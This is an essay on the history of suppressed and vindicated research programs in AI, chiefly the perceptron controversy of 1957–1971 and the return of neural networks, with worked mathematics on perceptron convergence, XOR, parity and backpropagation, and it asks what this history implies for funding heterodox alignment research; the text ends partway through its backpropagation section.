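# Dissenting research programs in AI: how they were suppressed, whether they were vindicated, and what follows for alignment research

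## The argument from AI's history, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, understanding a sentence or crossing a crowded room. Researchers have disagreed about how to do this since the field was named. At most times, one approach has had most of the funding and jobs while others survived with little, and some of those others later did very well. Neural networks, for example, are the basis of nearly all of today's AI but were out of favor for much of the late twentieth century.

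Some people draw a lesson from this history for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Alignment research also has leaders and marginal programs, and they argue that the leaders should be careful about what they push aside. Whether the lesson holds depends partly on what happened in the earlier cases and on what "suppressed" and "vindicated" mean, which people who tell the story seldom define.

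### Three programs

Symbolic AI builds intelligence out of explicit symbols, which a computer manipulates by programmed rules. Each symbol stands for something definite (a cat, a chess piece, the proposition that it is raining), and a programmer can read the rules. An early success was Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs in elementary logic. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon later stated the central belief of symbolic AI as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system that stores and transforms symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that no system without such symbols can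 be generally intelligent. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the mid-1960s to the 1980s.

Connectionism tries to build intelligence from neural networks, which consist of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, that pass signals along connections of varying strength. A learning procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths until the network's answers are right, so nobody has to write the rules. What the network learns is spread across its connections and need not match any concept a person could name. In January 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed a machine of this kind, the perceptron, which was meant to learn to give the same response to every image in a class. He expected its successors to translate languages and collate military intelligence.

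Embodied AI starts with a body acting in its surroundings. A symbolic robot senses the room, builds an internal map, plans a route and then moves. An embodied robot has little or no map. Its sensors drive its motors more or less directly, so an obstacle close on the left turns the wheels to the right. Many such couplings running at once produce behavior that looks purposeful. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the best-known advocate of this approach in the 1980s. Like connectionists, embodied AI researchers distrusted central symbols, but they relied less on learning and often designed the couplings by hand.

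These did not begin as separate camps. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a two-month study by ten people, and they listed the rule-governed use of language and "Neuron Nets" side by side among its topics. Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets. What followed, in outline:

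- 1956: The Dartmouth meeting takes place.
- 1957: Rosenblatt proposes the perceptron.
- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of simple neural networks.
- Late 1970s and early 1980s: Two US agencies, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, fund connectionist projects by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, as Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* records.
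- 1980s: Expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, attract a boom in public and private money. The boom collapses into an "AI winter". Connectionism revives, and Brooks builds his robots.
- 2011: IBM's Watson beats two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*
- 2012: A deep neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2024: John Hopfield and Hinton receive the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.
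- 2026: Neural networks are the mainstream, and one of their pioneers, Yann LeCun, has left Meta to launch a start-up. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a January interview in which LeCun discusses that move and the limits of large language models.

The history behind these dates is more complicated than a long contest between symbols and networks with one winner. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, neural networks did not at first drive AI's turn from rules to probabilities after the winter. Watson was not a neural network. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* describes it as a machine with explicit rules for language, retrieval and reasoning, and adds that many researchers still thought this was the way to build practical AI.

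### The argument in five premises

1. The leaders of AI suppressed minority research programs.
2. Later results vindicated those programs.
3. The suppression came from the field's social structure and not from the evidence of the time.
4. Alignment research has the same social structure.
5. So alignment research should protect its heterodox agendas, meaning the approaches that its main funders, employers and publication venues do not favor.

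In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) give a scholarly version of the first premise, writing that the symbolic movement long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. They gathered 106,278 publications on connectionist topics and 65,522 on symbolic ones, and charted the ratio of cited work in the two sets over time. Such a chart can date connectionism's decline but can't show whether suppression caused it.

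The premise about causes is harder to establish. According to Chauvet, symbolic researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s had "almost undisputed control" of research money, graduate programs, journals and conferences, so they had the means to suppress neural network research. But Chauvet also reports that symbolic programs were solving logic puzzles with relative ease, while neural networks needed a tremendous amount of calculation for the simplest pattern recognition. A field with perfectly fair institutions might also have moved money toward symbolic research, and the historical question is how much it would have moved.

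As evidence that alignment resembles early AI, critics point to where alignment researchers work and who pays them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies and well-funded nonprofits, rather than universities, increasingly do the work of making models safe. The essay *What just happened?* goes further and says the field's current paradigm has failed. It argues that researchers are often less open to alternatives because they want to stay inside existing networks of power and money. Both essays describe a concentration of resources, which does not by itself show that alignment has the structure AI had in 1970.

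AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, argues for a strong form of the practical conclusion, that a neglected approach will probably provide the answers to existential risks if humanity finds any. Its reasoning is based on expected value. A reviewer who rejects every proposal with a weak link will also reject proposals with a low but real chance of success, and some of those are worth trying when failure would be catastrophic. This reasoning could be right even if the history were quite different. But the conclusion might not follow even if the first three premises are true, because protecting dissenting research takes money from other work, and a funder can learn little from a list of dissenters who won without a count of those who lost.

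The histories also need to be read with care because of who wrote them. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, by Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning. The popular ones were mostly by practitioners, and tended to dwell on the author's own past, rely on anecdote and promote a particular view of the field. The survey classes Chauvet's paper as a "reflection", a practitioner's essay about the field at large. Memoirs by people who were out of favor and then triumphed are valuable evidence of how rejection felt, but weaker evidence of why it happened.

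### What a research program is

A research program is a line of work held together by core assumptions, methods and a community, and it outlives any single result. The idea comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, whose *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) describes a program as having a "hard core" of claims that its members decide not to give up, and around it a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change whenever a prediction fails. For example, if a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, a Newtonian keeps the theory and proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first. If no telescope finds the second planet, the Newtonian can propose that a cloud of dust hides it, and a satellite can look for the cloud. AI researchers do much the same. When a symbolic system fails, its builders add rules or improve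 the search but keep the symbols, and when a neural network fails, connectionists change the network or the training examples but keep the learning.

This could go on forever, so Lakatos needed a way to tell when stubbornness is productive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his test. A program is progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessors nor its rivals would have led anyone to expect, and if some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet decades ahead. A program is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their novel predictions keep failing. Lakatos's stock example was Marxism, whose defenders explained each unwelcome event after it had happened. The test needs some adapting for AI, which is partly engineering. There,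 the nearest thing to a novel fact is often a machine that does what its builders said it would and what rival machines cannot do.

Lakatos's test sets no deadline for a program to succeed. He required only intermittent successes, asked critics to "treat budding programmes leniently", and held that a degenerating program can recover. Defeats look decisive mainly in hindsight, sometimes decades later. So a funder can have good grounds for cutting the budget of a program that has produced nothing new for ten years, and the program can still turn out to be right.

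Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, described the scientific community that judges research programs. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "normal science" to mean research based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for further work. He wrote that such research "often suppresses fundamental novelties" because they threaten its basic commitments, but he thought it could not suppress them for very long.

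### Suppression and four things that look like it

Kuhn's "suppresses" is too broad to test the first premise. A community that ignores a strange idea because shared assumptions make its ordinary work go faster has not yet done anything wrong. Kuhn also didn't think that power usually decides scientific disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he rejected that reading of his book and looked for the deciding factors almost always within science, namely which ideas solved more problems.

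Suppression is better defined more narrowly, as a loss of money, publication, posts or students that exceeds what the evidence of the time warranted and results from the acts or rules of people with power in the field. The clearest case is from outside AI: Trofim Lysenko, a favorite of Stalin, gained control of Soviet biology and persecuted the geneticists who followed Mendel. Lakatos thought that no theory of scientific rationality would ever explain why their science vanished from the Soviet Union in the 1950s; the explanation requires knowing who had power and how they used it.

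A laboratory can also lose all its funding and staff for other reasons, such as refutation. For example, a group might claim that a robot can find its way around any building by smell. If the robot does no better than chance in trials in twelve buildings, and the funder ends the grant because of those results, the evidence justifies the group's loss.

Neglect involves no decision. For example, a schoolteacher might work out a sound way to train neural networks and publish it in a regional journal of farm statistics that nobody in AI reads for thirty years.

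When a project is technically infeasible, someone does decide to reject it, and for a sensible reason. For example, reviewers in 1965 might have seen nothing wrong with the idea of training a network on a billion photographs, but turned the proposal down because no computer of the day could store them.

A research program can also lose funding through ordinary competition. For example, an agency that can pay for ten projects might receive forty good proposals. A panel with members from several schools of thought ranks them by published criteria, and a plan for swarms of small robots comes eleventh. It would be suppression if the panelists all belonged to the same school and rejected the plan unread because they thought such work had already had its chance. The applicants might receive the same rejection letter in either case.

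Real cases will mix these. Suppose the photograph team's students come back in 1985 wanting a larger computer, and a panel declines to buy it because it wrongly believes networks were refuted. Their program is then both infeasible and suppressed, and the earlier verdict is part of the reason it is infeasible. A program can also lose its researchers without anyone in power acting against it. Lakatos noted that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a program and join another where success comes more easily. Each of them may be acting reasonably, even if the program ends up with no students.

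To apply the definition, a historian must reconstruct the evidence available when a program was rejected, without relying on later results. A program's eventual success does not show that rejecting it was unwarranted.

### Three tests of vindication

A research program is vindicated if it gains support after its field has rejected it, which can happen in three ways. It is vindicated by outcome if its central claim proved right, and by reasons if the claim proved right for the reasons its defenders gave at the time. It is vindicated by descent if the later success grew out of the program's methods, its results or the people it trained.

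An episode in chemistry, which Lakatos recounts at length, shows how the three differ. In 1815 William Prout proposed, anonymously, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed (chlorine's is about 35.5), and Prout blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades purifying chemicals to get rid of the fractions. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea baseless. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found the explanation while studying the physics of the atom. An element can consist of several kinds of atom, now called isotopes, which behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

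Prout does well on outcome, since the weights of single isotopes are close to whole numbers. His result on reasons is mixed. He was right that the samples were mixtures, but his program assumed that chemistry could separate them, and it can't. He fails on descent, since the decisive step was, according to Lakatos, a side-result of progress in a distant research program. Lakatos remarked that Prout's followers lacked the imagination to try separating elements with powerful centrifuges.

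Any judgment of a research program's outcome also needs a date, because the outcome can change. The most celebrated AI system of 2011 was IBM's Watson, which did not rely mainly on neural networks, so anyone who judged neural networks by it would have underrated them.

The tests matter to the argument about alignment in different ways. If a rejected program was right but the field reached the same conclusion by another route, as chemistry did, withholding support from the program delayed the field at most, and perhaps not even that. The case for protecting unpopular work is much stronger where the later success descended from the people who had kept working on the program, because their persistence made a difference. Vindication by reasons bears on whether a sensible funder could have predicted the success. A program may also be worth supporting without passing any of the three tests. Lakatos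 thought the long effort to purify the elements would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had been completely without foundation.

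## Closing a controversy: the perceptron, 1957 to 1971

People who say that AI's leaders suppressed a program that was right usually begin with the perceptron. The popular version of its history is only partly true. In that version, Rosenblatt built a machine that learned, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that it could not compute one very simple function, and funders then abandoned neural networks for more than a decade. But researchers had known about this limitation for years, two of the three leading American groups had turned to other work by about 1966, and Minsky and Papert's book proved much less than many of its readers thought.

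### How a perceptron learns

*perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and documents about Rosenblatt, describes the three kinds of unit in his machine. Sensory units formed a 20-by-20 grid called the "retina". Each association unit added up signals from some of the points on the grid, and a smaller number of response units added up the association units' signals and gave the answer. Learning changed only the connections from the association units to the response units, while the wiring from the retina to the association units stayed fixed.

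Take a single response unit. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the outputs of the association units (1 for on, 0 for off), let w₁, …, wₙ be the strengths, or weights, of their connections, and let θ be a threshold. The unit's output y is

y = 1 if w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ > θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

To train the machine, someone shows it a picture and supplies the correct answer t, which is also 1 or 0. The machine then adjusts each weight and the threshold:

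new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (t − y)φᵢ and new θ = old θ − (t − y).

If the answer is correct, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit did not fire when it should have, the weight of every connection that was carrying a signal increases by 1 and the threshold decreases by 1. If it fired when it should not have, those weights decrease by 1 and the threshold increases by 1.

Rosenblatt's main theoretical result was the perceptron convergence theorem. If any setting of the weights and threshold classifies all the training examples correctly, this rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts with. The proof treats the threshold as one more weight and flips the sign of every example whose correct answer is 0, so that a correct answer always means a positive total. Let u be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that gives every example a total of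 at least some positive margin γ, and let R be the length of the longest example. Each correction adds a misclassified example to the current weights w, which raises the overlap w·u by at least γ. It also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the example's total was not positive. If the weights start at zero, then after k corrections w·u is at least kγ and the length of w is at most R√k. Because u has length 1, w·u can't exceed the length of w, so kγ ≤ R√k, and k is at most R²/γ².

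Minsky did not believe this result when he first heard it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, reports that he came to accept that Rosenblatt was right and then began to worry about what such a machine could not do. The theorem does not cover tasks for which no correct setting exists.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

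The simplest such task is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose one unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it directly from the inputs. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ ≥ 0. With either input on alone, it must fire, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ. But with both inputs on, the unit must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, which is a contradiction.

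Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit h fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers already knew all this before 1969. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any function of true-or-false inputs, as Liu (2024) recounts in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*. In 1961 the reviewer J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and added that multilayer networks could overcome them.

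Nobody had a good way to train the layers. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, but a trainer has no right answer for a hidden unit. If the network in the table gives a wrong output, the fault could lie in the weights going into h, the weight coming out of it, or both.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "local" as if they had agreed technical meanings, and they set out to build "a clear, sharp theory" of the ideas behind them. They considered a perceptron interesting only if its association units were limited to small computations, because a unit that could compute anything from the whole retina could do the entire task alone, leaving nothing to learn. So they defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points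 that any one association unit reads. In Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, a unit could read up to 40 of the 400 points. Minsky and Papert then looked for tasks that low-order perceptrons could still do as the retina grew.

XOR is easy by this measure, since one association unit that reads both points solves it. It matters because it is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of lit points is odd. The university course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* gives the theorem that parity on n points requires order n, which means at least one unit has to read all n points.

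The proof rests on how often a curve can cross a line. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Parity does not depend on where the lit points are, so the perceptron's total, averaged over every rearrangement of the points, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial in the number m of lit points, and its degree is at most k because no unit combines more than k points. But it must lie below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. It therefore crosses the threshold n times, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

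Connectedness is the task of telling whether all the lit points form a single piece. Here too the order grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some units would have to read many hundreds of them. Minsky and Papert also gave a neat argument about perceptrons whose units each read only a small disc of the retina. Take a figure in two pieces that is too long for any disc to reach both ends. Choose it so that a small change at the left end joins the pieces, a small change at the right end also joins them, and making both changes leaves two pieces again. Let L and L′ be the contribution of the units near the left end before and after the change there, R and R′ the same for the right end, and C everything else. The perceptron needs

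- L + R + C ≤ θ (two pieces)
- L′ + R + C > θ (one piece)
- L + R′ + C > θ (one piece)
- L′ + R′ + C ≤ θ (two pieces).

The two unconnected cases add up to at most 2θ. The two connected cases contain the same terms but add up to more than 2θ, which is impossible. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the ends of a figure in place of the inputs.

An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks. It can do one by counting the points, and the other by starting from a lit point, following its lit neighbors until they run out, and checking whether any lit point was missed. Minsky and Papert emphasized this comparison, which made their theorems an argument for symbolic AI as well as against perceptrons.

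The theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book contains little about machines with more layers beyond one paragraph of opinion. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to them, but proved nothing either way. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful convergence theorem for layered machines.

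Minsky was still defending the judgment more than forty years later. In *The problem with perceptrons*, a 2011 interview, he dismissed as a "false rumor" the belief that newer training methods had escaped the limits, and said that a machine needs internal loops in order to count. The claim about loops is wrong for a picture of fixed size. Nine rounds of the XOR network in the table, each combining the previous results in pairs, compute the parity of a 400-point retina without any loop. No unit reads more than three signals. Minsky was right in the weaker sense that a network of this kind has to grow with the picture, while a counting program does not.

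### A quarrel and its closing

Sociologists of science say a result has interpretative flexibility when people can read it in different ways. They say a controversy has reached closure when a field treats it as settled, whether or not the evidence settled it. Olazaran used both ideas to explain how researchers came to read theorems about single-layer machines as a verdict on neural networks in general.

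The dispute was more than ten years old when the book appeared. In July 1958 Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), showed the press a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. It distinguished squares on the left of a field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. This was a modest feat, because the machine grouped two pictures together if they overlapped enough on the retina, so it could not have separated squares from triangles scattered at random. The New York Times still reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

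Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers for such stories, and some of them deserved it. But in his laboratory's own magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". He was far more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background. He counted the figure problem, which is closely related to connectedness, among the most baffling obstacles the theory faced.

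Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people who attended conferences around 1960 remembered their arguments as entertainment. Minsky published his main objections in 1961, writing that randomly wired nets could probably never recognize a class such as "figures having two separated parts". He and Papert decided to write a book in about 1963 and spent years turning intuitions into proofs. By 1969 the objections were old, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these objections had done damage by the mid-1960s.

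Minsky and Papert were motivated partly by how research money was being spent. Minsky told Olazaran that they began work on the theory when neural network groups were asking for money to build bigger machines and did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" in the energy behind the research, and that part of their drive came from seeing funds go to misleading applications. The often-quoted phrase that they "set out to kill the perceptron" comes from Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 New Yorker profile of Minsky, and Bernstein immediately added "or, at least, to establish its limitations". Their motives do not make their proofs less valid, but they were influential people in a rival program trying to affect where the money went.

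The neural network groups had meanwhile been breaking up. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, led one of them. He and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a learning rule called LMS, which adjusts a unit's weights to reduce its average squared error, and the group had built networks on it. They tried to extend the training to two layers by changing as few first-layer units as possible until the outputs were correct. This worked in small experiments, but they found no general rule. Widrow said that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive filters, where a single unit with the LMS rule worked very well. It let an antenna suppress a jamming signal, and engineers elsewhere used the method to cancel echoes on telephone lines and speed up modems. When Minsky and Papert's book came out, Widrow thought it was good mathematics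 about machines much simpler than the ones his group had studied, but he had no wish to return to neural networks.

At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and their colleagues worked on a machine called Minos. In a proposal to extend an Air Force contract by a year, the institute asked to combine theory with experiments on different network structures and training rules, and hoped eventually for a "calculus" of adaptive networks (SRI, 2021). Funding for Minos ran out in 1966. Nilsson recalled thinking by then that they had gone about as far as they could. Rosen recalled that each further step was getting harder and did not look worth much. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build Shakey, a robot that planned its movements from an internal model of its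 rooms. Minsky, who had been a consultant to the group, thought its switch to symbolic AI was a good example of the perceptron's decline. Rosen remembered that it took a year and a half to two years to sell the robot to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons, which were his team's background.

So when *Perceptrons* appeared, almost nobody was left to answer it. The main reply came in 1970 from David Block, a mathematician at Cornell and a colleague of Rosenblatt's. According to the online article *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), Block praised Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but thought the title misleading, because they used the word perceptron for only some of the machines it covered. Block wrote that perceptron researchers had taken the simple machine as a temporary handhold,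 and its critics had mistaken it for the final structure. He also denied that parity and connectedness were fair tests, because people fail them too, and a good model of human perception would fail where people do. No one can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart by eye.

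This is a good reply to the theorems about parity and connectedness. It answers the perceptron's other weakness much less well, since people recognize a square wherever it appears and the simple perceptron did not. Block could only point to several difficult lines of work on layered machines that he thought promising. His readers had to choose between his hope and Minsky and Papert's intuition, with almost no evidence for either. Olazaran argues persuasively that most of them chose the program that was already succeeding.

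Olazaran goes further and holds that a position's technical superiority results from the closure of a controversy, so it can never explain that closure. His own interviews are the best evidence against this. Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen all said that they had failed to train layered networks, and none of them described the failure as something opponents had persuaded them of. Both sides accepted the failure at the time, though they could draw different conclusions from it.

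In 1976, after the controversy had closed, Newell and Simon cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligent activity might come about as evidence for their physical symbol system hypothesis. Neural networks had been such a competing hypothesis in the early 1960s. By 1976 few people were developing it, partly because the field had concluded that it was hopeless, so its absence was weak evidence that symbols were the only way to produce intelligence.

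### Who paid for what

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with little money after the other groups had left. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run ONR's funding in this area, told Olazaran that the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA provided about 75 percent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. It concentrated the money on a few centers, chiefly the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie-Mellon and Stanford, where the founders of symbolic AI worked. Those centers also had computers, while the SRI group did not get one for simulating its networks until 1964.

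Rosenblatt never attracted funding on ARPA's scale. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt offered traditional science with no large practical payoff. He was also sure that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money "well before" *Perceptrons* appeared, which means the book cannot have been what first stopped Rosenblatt's program from growing.

Some of Rosenblatt's obstacles were unrelated to his research. Marshall Yovits, who funded the perceptron at ONR in its early years, said the military never gave Rosenblatt a security clearance because he had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War. ONR worked with him anyway. No one in Olazaran's account testified that the lack of clearance lost him a particular grant, but it can hardly have helped a scientist who depended on military agencies.

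The Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's budget for 1970, limited the department's support to research with direct relevance to a military need. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, his Cornell colleague Richard O'Brien called him a victim of the amendment, and said that he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the money "melted like summer snow". That figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, unless O'Brien was adding up several grants, including those for Rosenblatt's separate experiments on memory in rats. The amendment may well have hurt Rosenblatt in his last two years, but it came too late to explain much of his field's decline, which had begun about five years earlier. Growth in federal science funding had been slowing since 1965, and agencies were already asking for quicker results before the amendment passed.

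Rosenblatt spent part of those years working on a perceptron that he wanted to be able to see, hear and speak. It was called Tobermory, after a cat in a story by Saki, and its hardware filled a large room. He died in a boating accident on July 11, 1971, his 43rd birthday.

### Could they have succeeded anyway?

A rival explanation involves no hostility. Nobody in the 1960s could train a layered network, and the hardware was too weak for large ones, so a sensible funder would have moved on regardless of what Minsky thought.

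The training problem explains much of what happened up to 1966. Three well-funded, talented groups worked on it, and all of them got stuck. But their failure does not show that the problem was too hard for the time. Only a few people worked on it, for a few years, and backpropagation, the training method that later succeeded, needs no mathematics beyond ordinary calculus.

Yovits thought that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period", before engineers could put large numbers of components on a chip, and that a big perceptron would have been pointless even if someone had paid for it. Denicoff said that a funding program usually makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years, and that he had often heard researchers plead for one more year and one more million dollars. Both men were explaining their own agency's decisions two decades later, so their accounts call for some caution.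 But Yovits was not hostile to the perceptron, and he complained to Olazaran that many people at MIT had disparaged everything Rosenblatt did. His skepticism about building a large machine does not bear on whether anyone should have kept looking for a training rule, which would have cost much less.

In an online argument with a computer engineer, Yuxi Liu estimated what the hardware of the time could do. Liu used the example of TD-Gammon, a neural network of the early 1990s that learned to play strong backgammon by playing against itself. Training it took about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. Liu assumed that in 1970 one dollar bought hardware capable of a million operations a second, and concluded that $10,000 worth could have trained TD-Gammon in about a day.

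The calculation is wrong as stated. At that price $10,000 would buy 10¹⁰ operations a second, and the training would take 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. The assumed price is also far too low. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, cost around $5 million and performed roughly ten million operations a second in practice. The training would have taken two million seconds on it, or 23 days. A single successful run would have cost about $63,000, assuming the machine stayed in service for five years. That is more than one of ONR's grants, and the research would also have involved many unsuccessful runs.

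Liu's other estimate holds up better. SRI's Minos II, from 1962, stored its weights in a grid of magnetic cores, and circuits of that type could run at up to 10,000 cycles a second. A machine that updated 10,000 weights on every cycle would make 10⁸ updates a second and could train TD-Gammon in about two days. The components existed, but nobody had such a machine, and backpropagation would have needed extra circuitry that someone would have had to design.

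The engineer objected mainly to the cost. A conventional processor runs a short program by reusing the same small piece of circuitry. A neural network has to use all its weights each time it produces an answer, so it needs either a lot of circuitry or a lot of traffic to and from memory, and both were expensive. The engineer also doubted that the results would have been worth the money. Backgammon has no industrial use. An early digit-reading network might have saved the post office a little money, but other methods could read printed characters with much smaller programs.

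These objections make it unlikely that neural networks could have competed with symbolic programs in 1970, whoever controlled the budgets, but they do not explain why so few people kept looking for a way to train these networks. The XOR network in the table has only five weights and two thresholds, so researchers could have tested a training rule on it with any computer of 1965.

### How much of it was suppression

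Widrow moved from a problem he could not solve to one he could, and nobody took anything away from him. His departure was therefore not suppression.

SRI is a more doubtful case. Its funding ended after its results had stalled, as funding should. But Rosen also met resistance at ARPA to a symbolic robot, and objections to perceptrons had no bearing on whether that robot would work. Some reviewers may have worried, fairly, that his team was new to symbolic programming. Others apparently held the team's past against it.

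When Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, they left out neural networks. They admitted to a bias and defended it by saying that progress in that approach was "barely discernible". That judgment was defensible in 1963, but it meant that students who learned the field from the book saw only one side of it, years before Minsky and Papert published their proofs.

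On the evidence of the time, ARPA had good reason to refuse Rosenblatt a large machine, because he did not know how to train the layers that would have made it worth building. But the evidence did not support the field's conclusion after 1969, drawn from theorems about one layer of weights, that networks with several layers were not worth studying. Minsky later offered an innocent explanation for the lack of research that followed, saying that he and Papert had been greedy and solved all the easy problems, leaving nothing for students to do. That may be true of single-layer perceptrons, but it can't be true of multilayer ones, because their book had named training them as an important open problem. Four or five grants the size of ONR's would have kept a few people working on that problem, for less than ARPA could spend on a single project.

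## Neural networks return, are rejected again and win, 1980 to 2012

Researchers in the 1960s could not train a network's hidden units because nobody knew what a hidden unit's output should be. In the 1980s a method called backpropagation solved that problem, and neural networks became popular again. By 2000 they were out of favor once more, this time among researchers who also wanted machines to learn from examples. There is more evidence about how this second rejection worked than about the first, including some from peer review, but much of it comes from the people who were rejected.

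### Backpropagation on a small network

Backpropagation needs a different kind of unit. A perceptron's unit is either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the output as it was, and the trainer learns nothing about which direction is better. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their total input s rises:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The slope of this curve is σ(1 − σ). The slope lets the trainer calculate how a slight change in any weight would affect the network's error. In gradient descent, the trainer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

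A simple example network has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The weights from the input to the hidden units are a₁ and a₂, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are v₁ and v₂. The network has no thresholds, to keep the arithmetic short. The input x is 1, the weights are a₁ = a₂ = 0, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, and the correct answer t is 1.

1. Run the network forward. Each hidden unit has a total of 0 and outputs σ(0) = 0.5. The output unit's total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so y = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622.
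2. Compute the error signal at the output, which is the shortfall times the slope: δ = (t − y) × y(1 − y) ≈ 0.378 × 0.235 ≈ 0.089.
3. Pass the signal back. Each hidden unit receives δ times the weight that connects it to the output, times its own slope of 0.25. So δ₁ ≈ 0.089 × 2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.044 and δ₂ ≈ 0.089 × (−1) × 0.25 ≈ −0.022. The first hidden unit should have been more active and the second less.
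4. Change each weight by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carried. (A trainer would normally also multiply by a small learning rate, which is 1 here.) The new weights are v₁ ≈ 2.044, v₂ ≈ −0.956, a₁ ≈ 0.044 and a₂ ≈ −0.022.

With these weights, the network outputs about 0.639, which is closer to 1. The trainer repeats the steps over all the examples, often thousands of times.

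The third step applies the chain rule from calculus, and in a deeper network it is repeated at each layer. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, while nudging the weights one at a time to see the effect would take a separate forward pass for every weight.

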